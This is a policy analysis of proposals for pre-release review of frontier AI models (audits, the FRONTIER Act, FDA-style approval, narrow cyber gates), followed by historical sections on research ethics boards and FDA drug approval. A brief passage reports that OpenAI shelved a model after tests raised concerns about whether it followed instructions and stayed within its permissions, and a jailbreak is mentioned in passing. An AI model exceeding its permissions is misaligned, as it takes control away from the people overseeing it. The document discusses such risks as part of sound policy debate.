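| Demis Hassabis's standards body | Frontier AI companies | Each model's dangerous capabilities, up to 30 days before release | Not at first; review later becomes a condition of US deployment |

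The FRONTIER Act creates no certificate that a developer could lose, but it would allow fines of up to $1 million a day if a developer broke its own framework, refused an auditor access or misled the government. If an auditor found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do, and the auditor would then judge whether that was enough. Later regulations would set when the developer must fix the weakness.

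### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In July, the White House was also considering a version developed with the Treasury Secretary's involvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

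Hassabis's version of this idea would examine models one by one, though people often group the idea with private auditing. Once review became compulsory, models would need approval, or something close to it, from a different kind of body before release. Hassabis has an obvious interest in the design because his company's models would be subject to review.

The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI officials from the NSA and NIST, supports the general idea but lists several unsolved problems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies took money from the companies whose debt they rated, and an AI body funded by AI companies could face the same conflict of interest. The article proposes paying for the safety standards entirely with money from outside the industry and letting AI companies fund shared testing tools. The body would also be a major target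 for spies because it would have access to every leading developer's unreleased models. There is still no settled science of how to test those models.

Government supervision could put AI review under the president's control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that after a Supreme Court decision in June, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the model used for international accounting standards. The board that writes those standards has been independent of the industry since 2001, and public regulators can veto its members but do not write its rules. Under this model, auditors would check AI developers against a standard written by neither the companies nor the White House.

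### Outside evaluators the companies already use

Some outside evaluators already work with developers in roughly this way, though no law requires it. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR said the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

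The terms of outside testing vary a good deal. METR tested a version of GPT-5.6 in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). An evaluator working under such terms can still find problems, but the public can't be sure of hearing about them.

The public could see more of the process in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the automated research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining how it conducted the review and how the two versions differed. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated.

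Developers have their own reasons to invite outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help confirm the company's safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust in its testing.

These arrangements show that outsiders can examine a developer closely without holding up each release. They are weaker evidence about enforcement, because the companies volunteered and the evaluators can't make a developer change anything. We also don't know whether companies would keep granting access after a very damaging report.

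### Who writes the standard?

The most serious objection to developer audits is that auditors may check companies only against plans the companies wrote themselves, so a developer could pass by promising little and doing what it promised.

Ball calls this a legitimate criticism. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, and that the leading developers are best placed to write a decent one. He expects auditors to learn quickly from working inside several companies, and thinks the auditors or a government agency could eventually write a common standard. This is plausible, but the public would have to rely on the companies' own rules during the years when, according to Ball, progress is fastest.

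The FRONTIER Act deals with the objection more directly. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework, and auditors of the very largest developers would judge whether safeguards were adequate as well as whether the company had followed them. Safeguards would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which also partly meets Out of Control's demand that reviewers count the benefits of release. Auditors would still need a lot of judgement to apply that test, since no one can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk.

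The developer would also choose and pay its auditor. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result, and an auditor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. But the bill also protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence would be the main deterrent to careless verification. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The Cato Institute worries instead that auditors with a reason to be aggressive will push developers to restrict lawful speech.

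The companies seem fairly comfortable with the idea. In September OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That could mean the audits would be too easy, or that, after June, developers would accept quite demanding rules in exchange for knowing what they were.

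Even a strict auditor might review a particular model too late. Under the bill, a very large developer could release a model the day after its auditor's report, and the next regular report might be six months away. The auditor would have to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer held, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment, but neither would have to happen before the model is released to the public.

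## The case for binding review before release

People who want binding review disagree about how much a developer should have to prove. Some would make a developer show that its model is safe, as a drug company must for a new drug. Others would apply the requirement only to models that can do a few very dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems on a large scale.

### General approval on the FDA's pattern

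In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He was speaking on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. According to a Chinese news report on the episode (IT之家, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026), he said that nobody can simply invent a drug and start selling it, because the maker must first convince the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars. Hinton thought AI should face a process at least that demanding.

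He also thought there was little time. People already use AI to improve AI, and he said things might get much worse within a year or two, though he called this speculation. In April he had compared unregulated AI to speeding with no steering wheel, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026).

虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer account of the same interview, reports that Hinton considers AI too valuable to science, medicine and education to stop. At the moment, a company can release a model and fix problems as they appear. He wants companies to be required to supply evidence of safety, which independent evaluators would assess before the launch. The idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators, which left him slightly more hopeful about Congress, although he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI.

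A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's range spends $1 billion on AI over three years, so a billion-dollar approval would cost as much as all its other AI work in that period. The largest developers could afford it. The billion-dollar comparison also doesn't settle what evidence would be enough, which was the main objection to Hassett's similar idea in May.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a process in which developers would have to demonstrate safety through extensive testing, analysis and threat modelling (working out who might misuse a model and how). The government could require developers to get permission before training a model, before releasing its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and before selling online access to it. A review that starts before training would partly answer Helen Toner's concern that barriers to release do nothing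 about the models a company uses internally. It would also give the government far more control over research.

### What Congress has considered

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the Senate in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, has some of these features. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

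Under the bill, the department couldn't refuse a model because of its test results. It would give the developer a formal report on the risks, and a developer that had cooperated fully could then release the model however bad the report was. But a developer that was unsure whether it had done enough to comply might still wait for the department to finish its tests, and the bill sets no deadline for them.

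Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

By September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a proposal closer to Hinton's idea. Their draft included a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would put the burden of proof on developers, but "reasonable steps" is a much easier standard to meet than "safe".

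The Ban Superintelligence Act, whose sponsors include Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, goes well beyond Hinton's proposal. AI companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence just to work on "advanced" AI, and the department's secretary would decide what counts as advanced (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

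### A narrow gate

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues for a much smaller requirement. Its author works at NYU Stern's Center for Business and Human Rights, whose director had proposed FDA-style vetting. The article concedes that the FDA is an imperfect model because a drug is a fixed compound, while an AI model's behavior depends on later training, what users ask and which systems it connects to.

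The article argues that cybersecurity is an exception because its tests are relatively objective. A model either exploits a real software vulnerability or it doesn't. Executive Order 14409 already provides for a cyber benchmark and a threshold, so on this view the government only has to make review compulsory for models above that threshold.

That is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, since the reviewer would be testing for one measurable ability. But a binding gate would also need a standard for safeguards, which is more than the article suggests. The benchmark can show which models need review but not which should pass, because a model that is excellent at hacking might be fine to release behind strong safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about that in June, and a better hacking test wouldn't have measured how serious the Amazon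 jailbreak was.

Another problem with the narrow version is that it would cover hacking but leave out biological weapons, which could kill far more people. The review would be limited to what testers can measure well, and the article says it is much harder to agree on tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Adding biology would make the list of harms more sensible, but the tests would be easier to dispute.

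Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to submit models before release, but the review would not be binding. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before releasing it. They would not need the NSA's approval, and the agency could not make them fix anything. Bill text that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or "public health or safety". This definition avoids the problems of counting computing operations, but it covers a broad range of risks.

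Anthropic has drafted its own bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and in effect only the Commerce Department could stop a model.

| Proposal | Models covered | What the developer must do | Could the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's proposal | AI products before launch | Convince a regulator that the product is safe | Yes |
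| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Trained with over 10^26 operations | Take part in testing and hand over materials | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
| Just Security's narrow gate | Above a government cyber threshold | Submit to review before release | Yes, though the standard for passing is still open |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | Strong at tasks that pose serious risks | Give the NSA access 21 days before release | No |
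| Ban Superintelligence Act | "Advanced" AI, as a secretary defines it | Get a permit before doing the work | Yes |

### Why supporters think review must be binding

The case for binding review starts from harms that nobody can undo. Mark and Scher point out that governments usually regulate after a disaster. The United States, for example, created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think this would be too late for an AI system that surpassed human intelligence and pursued goals its makers never intended. Compensation would not help much either, because a developer can't pay more than it owns.

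This reasoning is much stronger for models that could contribute to mass deaths, and for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, than for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. A company can withdraw the chatbot, and a court can order the company to pay damages. The reasoning therefore supports the narrow gate better than it supports Hinton's proposal, unless reviewers can't tell in advance which models belong in the dangerous group.

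Supporters also argue that a company may want to delay a release but be unable to afford to. Suppose two developers, like the one in the earlier liability example, each face an expected loss of $500 million of their own if they launch now, and two more months of testing would remove the risk. If only one waits, it loses $2 billion in business to the other.

Each developer then does better by launching, whatever the other does. If its rival waits, launching gains it $2 billion in business at an expected cost of $500 million. If its rival launches, launching too keeps it from losing $2 billion. So both launch, neither gains any business, and each bears the expected cost. A rule that makes both wait would spare them that cost.

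According to Rogelberg (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, Hinton said in March that tech companies were focused on short-term profits. Competition doesn't always decide what companies release, however. No law required OpenAI to shelve its latest model in the autumn, but IT之家 reports that it did so because tests had raised concerns about whether the model followed instructions and stayed within its permissions.

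A national rule also leaves foreign developers free to launch elsewhere, and the two companies in the example could lose customers to them. An international regulator would handle this better. Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for one in October, according to Nichols (2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Agreeing on such a regulator would presumably take much longer than passing an American law.

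A simpler weakness of voluntary review is that a developer can refuse it. The Just Security article says such a system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Companies that cooperate today may change their minds, and a reckless company or one controlled by a hostile government might never cooperate. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made a similar point in a letter to Senate leaders, available from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The coalition welcomed the companies' recent commitments to transparency but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for mandatory standards set by the government, and for independent evaluation before companies deploy models, including internally.

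### Written rules or unwritten ones

Officials can also apply a voluntary system unequally. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, months before the Commerce Department forced the company's models offline. Officials described OpenAI's model as "Mythos-like", but it got a staged release instead. The left-leaning think tank also imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and keeping it from the Democrats.

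An outsider can't tell whether officials treated Anthropic unfairly, because there was no published standard to compare the two decisions with. According to the article, the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and another administration might have done the same.

The article's main claim is that the United States already has a licensing system for frontier AI. It says of the administration's actions, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." If that is right, companies will still have to ask officials for permission if a formal gate is rejected, but under rules they can't see. Londoño reached much the same view of the informal reviews from the libertarian side, so this part of the case doesn't depend on wanting more regulation.

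The article calls for clear processes for frontier models and a temporary power to restrict one, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. It doesn't call for Congress to require approval for every frontier model, and the argument for written rules doesn't imply that Congress should. The article describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congress could also pass a law that only bans informal approval. So the argument for written rules is strong, but the rules could be quite permissive.

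### Would any gate grow?

Some critics think a modest review law would soon become a strict one. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) acknowledges that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the Energy Department no real regulatory power, but calls the bill's requirement to hand over information, backed by fines, a de facto regulatory scheme "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort".

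Supporters can reply that how much review grows depends on how Congress designs the law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill limits growth in two ways. The department can propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but the change takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution approving it. The programme also ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, by contrast, the secretary could move the threshold without anyone else's approval.

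But the limits in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill are poorly suited to preventing mission creep, because they restrict which models the department tests while leaving the list of harms broad. That list includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", so testers could spend years studying unemployment without exceeding their mandate. The department must also recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days, so critics have a point when they worry that its role will expand. Binding review limited to a short list of catastrophic capabilities would be harder to broaden.

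Limits on the department's authority also have a drawback. If the 10^26 threshold turns out to miss dangerous models, the department will have to wait for Congress to fix it. Mark and Scher warn that even ordinary agency procedures may be too slow for AI.

Supporters also answer that a clear statute restrains officials better than improvised orders do. If the law lists two dangers, a developer can go to court when a reviewer blocks its model over a different one. In June, Anthropic had no such list to cite, and the export control law kept most challenges out of court. Mark and Scher argue that an approval system needs a new statute in any case, because courts expect Congress to explicitly authorise decisions this important.

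The restraint works only if officials can't bypass the statute. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would leave export controls as they are, so the government could clear a model through the Energy Department and still suspend it through Commerce. The FRONTIER Act would close that route for emergency suspensions, and binding review would need a similar clause.

### Four disputed questions

The disagreement between supporters and opponents of binding review depends mostly on four questions:

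- **Do reviewers drift towards caution?** Opponents expect officials to keep asking for more tests to avoid blame. Supporters are at least as worried that companies or the White House will push reviewers to approve models too easily.
- **What does delay cost?** A few weeks may matter little if a model is dangerous and quite a lot if defenders need it. Even some sceptics accept a short wait. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new AI rules but calls short delays to finish safety testing a reasonable compromise.
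- **Do legal limits hold?** The case for a narrow gate assumes that a list of harms, a deadline or an end date will still restrain reviewers after a frightening incident. Opponents doubt it.
- **Does AI resemble the precedents?** Both sides use the FDA as evidence, even though AI models are harder to test than drugs and go out of date much faster.

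## Did research ethics boards expand beyond protecting subjects?

The National Research Act of 1974 applied to institutions that wanted federal health money for biomedical or behavioural research. Thirty years later, many American universities also required historians to get approval before interviewing people, and hospitals were not sure whether a project to reduce infections counted as research on human subjects. Federal rules caused some of this expansion, but universities took on much of it voluntarily.

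### How interviews came under review

The historian Zachary Schrag traces the expansion from before the Act in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010). In February 1966, the Public Health Service began requiring review of the clinical research it funded, and by the end of that year it had extended the policy to social science. Schrag argues that officials designed the rules around medical experiments, never properly investigated whether interviews and surveys harmed anyone, and hardly listened to the scholars who conducted them.

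In 1981 the health department tried to limit the rules by exempting most surveys and interviews and applying its requirements only to research it conducted or funded. But that same year the FDA extended its review requirements for experimental products to doctors in private practice, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

Two other developments weakened the exemption. Many universities promised the government that they would apply the rules to all their research, whoever paid for it. In 1995, federal guidance advised that researchers should not decide whether their own work was exempt. This was sensible, since researchers have an interest in the answer, but it meant that a historian with an exempt project still had to send it to the board's office for confirmation.

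By the early 2000s, scholars were complaining loudly about these boards. C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues at the University of Illinois popularised the term "mission creep" for the boards' expansion in a 2005 report known as the Illinois White Paper. The university's announcement of the report, *Boards that oversee human-subject research need overhaul*, called the trend a threat to academic freedom. In AHA (2006), the American Historical Association raised a different concern, that boards that spend their energy on low-risk work have less left for dangerous research. If so, mission creep harms research subjects as well as scholars. However, the White Paper came out of a conference and offered more expert judgment than measurement.

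The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) agreed with historians' groups in 2003 that most oral history fell outside the rules, but many universities kept reviewing it. Journalism scholars had similar trouble. *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review* reports that about five years after the Illinois panel met, Esther Thorson of the University of Missouri had reached an arrangement with her own board but still called the national situation "a fairly horrendous problem". Federal agencies excluded oral history and journalism in 2017, when they revised the Common Rule, the regulations they share, and the exclusion took effect in 2019.

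Interviews can harm the people who take part. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men having sex in public toilets, traced them through their licence plates and later interviewed many of them at home under a false pretext. If exposed, the men could have lost their jobs and marriages. Congress created ethics boards to review studies that put people at this kind of risk.

### Why universities became stricter

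In May 1999, federal officials suspended research on human subjects at Duke University's medical centre, largely because of failings in how its board worked and kept records. They took action against several other universities over the next two years. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in 2001 after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The federal Office for Human Research Protections responded to her death by suspending nearly all of Johns Hopkins' federally funded research on people for several days.

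Such a suspension stops hundreds of studies that nobody has complained about. A university administrator trying to prevent one can't easily prove that the board thought hard about each study, but can produce minutes, signed forms and a correctly worded consent document. The extra paperwork is a greater burden on the researchers than on the administrator. The White Paper listed fear of lawsuits and exaggerated precautions against shutdowns among the causes of mission creep. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, a paper about research on improving veterans' health care, also warned that vague guidelines and worries about liability could lead boards to apply unnecessary standards.

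OHRP averaged only seven inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, covering less than 1% of the boards it oversees by GAO's calculation, while the FDA averaged 133. The FDA's policy is to return to each board within five years, but officials told GAO that they don't track whether they do. A university board that reviews drug trials can therefore expect an occasional inspection, and the inspector will ask for good records. That fits the idea that fear of sanctions made boards stricter, but the timing also fits the simpler explanation that the deaths rightly made boards more careful.

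The best evidence that boards came to concentrate on paperwork is a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88% of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Among reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21% did not address how to reduce that risk.

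Board staff may have dealt with some of those questions before the meeting. Panels also often asked for changes to a study's design, which critics consider outside the panels' job. Some of those requests were probably legitimate, because a badly designed experiment exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. But it is hard to see why a panel with time to edit the consent form would not compare the study's risks and benefits.

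### The Michigan checklist

In 2003 Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, began working with more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. A checklist reminded doctors of five steps, such as washing their hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. In December 2006 he and his colleagues reported that the median rate had fallen from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months.

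The Johns Hopkins board had decided that the project did not need its full review. OHRP investigated after a complaint and concluded in 2007 that the board was wrong, because the team was studying human subjects and should have addressed their consent. The researchers stopped collecting data. The surgeon Atul Gawande attacked OHRP's decision in the *New York Times*, and in February 2008 OHRP announced that the hospitals could keep using the checklist because they were now using it for treatment, not research. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for a quicker review and a waiver of patients' consent.

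OHRP had a reasonable legal argument. The team introduced a change, measured what happened and published the results, which is a fair description of research. But the definition of research has little to do with danger. Doctors already knew all five steps were good practice. Any hospital could have adopted the checklist without asking a board, but these hospitals needed review because they wanted to learn whether it worked.

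The main results were already public when the data collection stopped, and doctors could go on washing their hands, so regulators had not taken a life-saving checklist away from patients, though critics sometimes describe the case that way. Stopping the data collection probably meant that follow-up data were lost and the checklist spread more slowly to other states. It may also have discouraged other hospitals from measuring their own improvements.

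### One study, many boards

Lee Green and colleagues unintentionally tested whether boards apply a common standard by running a low-risk observational study at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics, and they published the results in 2006. They had designed the study to qualify for quick review by a single board member. Ten sites handled it that way, while 31 required a full review. One site exempted it, although it did not qualify, and one rejected it as too risky.

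Most of the changes the boards wanted were small. About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, usually over the wording of the consent document, but only 12% required a substantive change. Twelve sites asked for provisions that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted. The team spent about 4,680 staff hours on the approvals, or roughly 109 per site.

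Boards also disagree about dangerous research. Silverman and colleagues (2001) compared how 16 hospitals' boards handled a trial of treatment for severe lung injury. One board waived informed consent, five allowed relatives to give it by telephone, and three let prisoners take part. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* (2012) describes differences among boards reviewing a study that only looked for safety risks in heart care.

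When boards disagree, some must be wrong, or at least their standards must differ, but the disagreement doesn't show which boards are wrong. In one study across five countries, researchers complained of an overzealous committee in New Zealand. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, points out that the New Zealand committee might equally have been the only one to notice the risks.

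### How long researchers wait

Slow approval is a separate problem from inconsistent decisions. Green's sites were an unusually bad case, with waits ranging from 52 to 798 days and a median of 286. A survey of 263 boards in 2017 and 2018, which GAO cites, found that a full review took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university boards.

Commercial boards, which have no ties to the institutions doing the research, tend to be faster. Two of them told GAO that approval took about three weeks, while two boards at research institutions said about 18 weeks. That sample is far too small to generalise from, but the reasons people gave GAO are plausible. University boards meet less often, and their members are mostly unpaid volunteers with other jobs. Those reasons have little to do with how strict the boards are, but some university boards also spend time trying to improve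 a study's design, which is a matter of strictness.

Researchers cause part of the delay too. In New South Wales, applications took an average of 77 days in 2012. Hunter reports that the researchers had them for 32 of those days, presumably making changes.

These studies each cover one point in time, so they don't show whether waits have grown. Silberman and Kahn reviewed the evidence in *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards* and concluded that review imposes a burden, but that nobody could validly estimate its size. They made an exception for multi-site studies reviewed by several local boards, where they concluded that the process is likely to be burdensome.

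### Estimating the deaths from delay

Simon Whitney, a doctor, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to count the lives that ethics regulation costs. They multiply four numbers:

deaths = *N* × *r* × *t* × *u*

Here *N* is the number of patients per month who could benefit from a treatment, *r* is the reduction in their risk of death, *t* is the delay in months, and *u* is the increase in the share of patients who get the treatment once the trial's results are out.

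Their example was ISIS-2, a large trial in the 1980s that gave heart attack patients aspirin and a drug that dissolves blood clots. British doctors could enrol a patient after merely mentioning the research, while American patients had to sign a form of 1,750 words. Britain recruited 177 patients a month and the United States only 12. If the United States had matched Britain's number, the trial would have finished about eight months sooner. The calculation is then

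19,633 × 5.6% × 8 × 75%,

which Whitney and Schneider put at 6,538 American deaths. (The rounded figures shown here give slightly more.)

The result depends heavily on the length of the delay. The trial's investigators assumed six months, which would mean about 4,900 deaths. If Americans had enrolled at the British rate per head, the trial would have ended 20 months sooner, and a delay of that length would mean about 16,300 deaths. The consent form also probably doesn't explain the whole difference in recruitment, since the trial was a British project run from Oxford. An Italian trial had already reported in 1986 that the clot-dissolving drug saved lives, so some American doctors would probably have started using it without ISIS-2.

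Hunter's more basic objection is that doctors ought to get informed consent whether or not a regulator requires it, so the time it takes shouldn't be attributed to regulation. This is largely right about ISIS-2, where little of the estimate comes from waiting for a board's decision. But Hunter also calculates that 77 days of waiting for approval would lead to 2,087 deaths by the same formula, and the duty to get consent doesn't justify that wait.

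He also points out that most trials are very different from ISIS-2, and that delaying a treatment that doesn't work causes no deaths. That is a good reason not to multiply 6,538 by the number of trials, but it doesn't invalidate the method, because Whitney and Schneider proposed adding up the deaths only for successful trials, with a separate estimate for each.

Hunter's last argument is that researchers do other work while they wait for review, so the total amount of research hardly changes. This seems to me the weakest of his objections, at least as a reply to complaints about lateness. If every new treatment arrives two months late, patients who need it during those months go without it, however busy the researchers were.

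### What the boards prevent

There is no estimate of the boards' benefit to compare with estimates of their cost. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards in 2011. The studies showed that boards differed in how they read the regulations, how long they took and what they decided, but none tested whether boards protect people. In 2023, GAO found that the two federal agencies responsible for boards had never assessed this either, although official bodies had been recommending it since 1998.

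A review board's effectiveness is hard to measure because, when nobody gets hurt in a study, the board may have removed the danger or the researchers may have been careful anyway. After GAO's report, OHRP asked its advisory committee how to measure effectiveness, and the committee answered in SACHRP (2023).

The abuses that led to the boards went well beyond Tuskegee. At the Willowbrook State School in New York, researchers deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis. In 1963, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. Consent rules and advance review by outsiders would probably have stopped both experiments. These cases are a strong argument for having some review, but they are little help in judging the value of the stricter review that followed 1999.

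Whitney later wrote a book about that stricter system. In a review of the book, the newsletter Astral Codex Ten estimates that the tightening since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths per decade and causes tens of thousands. The tightening could well cause more deaths than it prevents, since few people die in research and many die of the diseases it studies, but nobody has good data for either number. Boards also exist to prevent harms other than death, such as doctors enrolling a patient in an experiment without asking, which wrongs the patient even if the treatment works.

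Boards can also be too lax. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, investigators sent a plan for a fictitious medical device to three commercial boards, and one approved it.

### One board for multi-site studies

The government responded to duplicated reviews mainly by requiring a single board. The National Institutes of Health began applying this policy in 2018 to the multi-site studies it funds, and the revised Common Rule extended it in January 2020 to most federally supported research involving several American institutions. The FDA proposed a similar rule in 2022 for the research it regulates.

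Under such a rule, 43 boards can no longer give different answers about one study. But boards sometimes disagreed because one of them had seen a problem, and a single board's mistake now applies at every site. Institutions have to sign agreements that divide the responsibilities, so some local work remains. GAO reported that the change's effect on the protection of subjects was unclear, and that institutions had no way to assess the outside boards they now had to rely on.

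The rule may also send more work to commercial boards, which have more experience of reviewing for many sites. Their share of the drug research in FDA data rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The rule can't be the main cause, because most of that rise came before the 2020 requirement and the pandemic disrupted university research at the end of the period. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, dominate the commercial market. They earn more by reviewing more studies, which gives them a reason to be quick. That helps researchers, but some policymakers worry that it also gives the companies a reason to be lenient.

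### Purpose, strictness and delay

The charge of mission creep is only partly right. Boards came to cover many more activities, but they were still mostly looking for harm to the people under study, and under federal rules they should not weigh the long-range effects of what the research might discover. Their clearest departure from that purpose was trying to protect universities from sanctions and lawsuits, which can lengthen consent forms without making anyone safer. The government can reverse an expansion, as it did when it excluded oral history, but turning OHRP's 2003 position into a regulation took 14 years.

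There is better evidence that boards were strict about the wrong things. The sites in Green's study and the panels in Lidz's both spent a lot of effort on consent documents, and some boards that were fussy about wording missed risks or even increased them. Neither study has a baseline from before 1999, so we can't say how much stricter boards became.

The evidence that review has slowed over time is weak. Long waits were a serious problem for multi-site studies, often because several boards reviewed the same study. Using a single board addresses this without lowering the standard. A wait of about six weeks may be worth it for an ordinary study at one university, but after half a century of mandatory review, the government still can't say how much harm that review prevents.

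## Does the FDA delay drugs too long?

The FDA can point to a disaster that its review prevented, which ethics boards can rarely do. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but Frances Kelsey's review kept it off the US market. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that approval might have caused another 10,000 to 19,000 casualties in the United States. He also thought the FDA had been lucky. The drug's effects did not appear in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so more laboratory studies might not have revealed them.

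Some Americans took thalidomide anyway. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and about 20,000 patients took them. Ten babies with deformities were born to women who got the drug this way. The law didn't require doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

### The 1962 amendments

The law that followed began as a response to high prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on companies that charged a lot for new drugs of doubtful value. His reforms would probably have failed without thalidomide, a safety disaster that the old law had largely kept out of the country. Although Congress was responding to that disaster, the new law's main added requirement was proof that drugs work.

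Companies now had to support their claims with "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which the FDA took to mean at least two trials. The FDA could also stop or change tests on people, and a new drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency hadn't objected.

Drug applications had been getting longer before 1962, but they grew much faster afterwards. According to Seidman, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

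### Peltzman's estimate

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked whether patients had gained from the amendments. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting a model to data from 1948 to 1962. In the model, companies introduce more drugs when people buy more prescriptions and spend more on doctors, and fewer when many drugs are already available. The model predicted about 41 new entities per year after 1962. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall from that prediction to the amendments.

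Losing those drugs would have been good if most were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs would have fallen as doctors learned from experience. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had an average market share of 8.3% one year after launch and the same share after four years.

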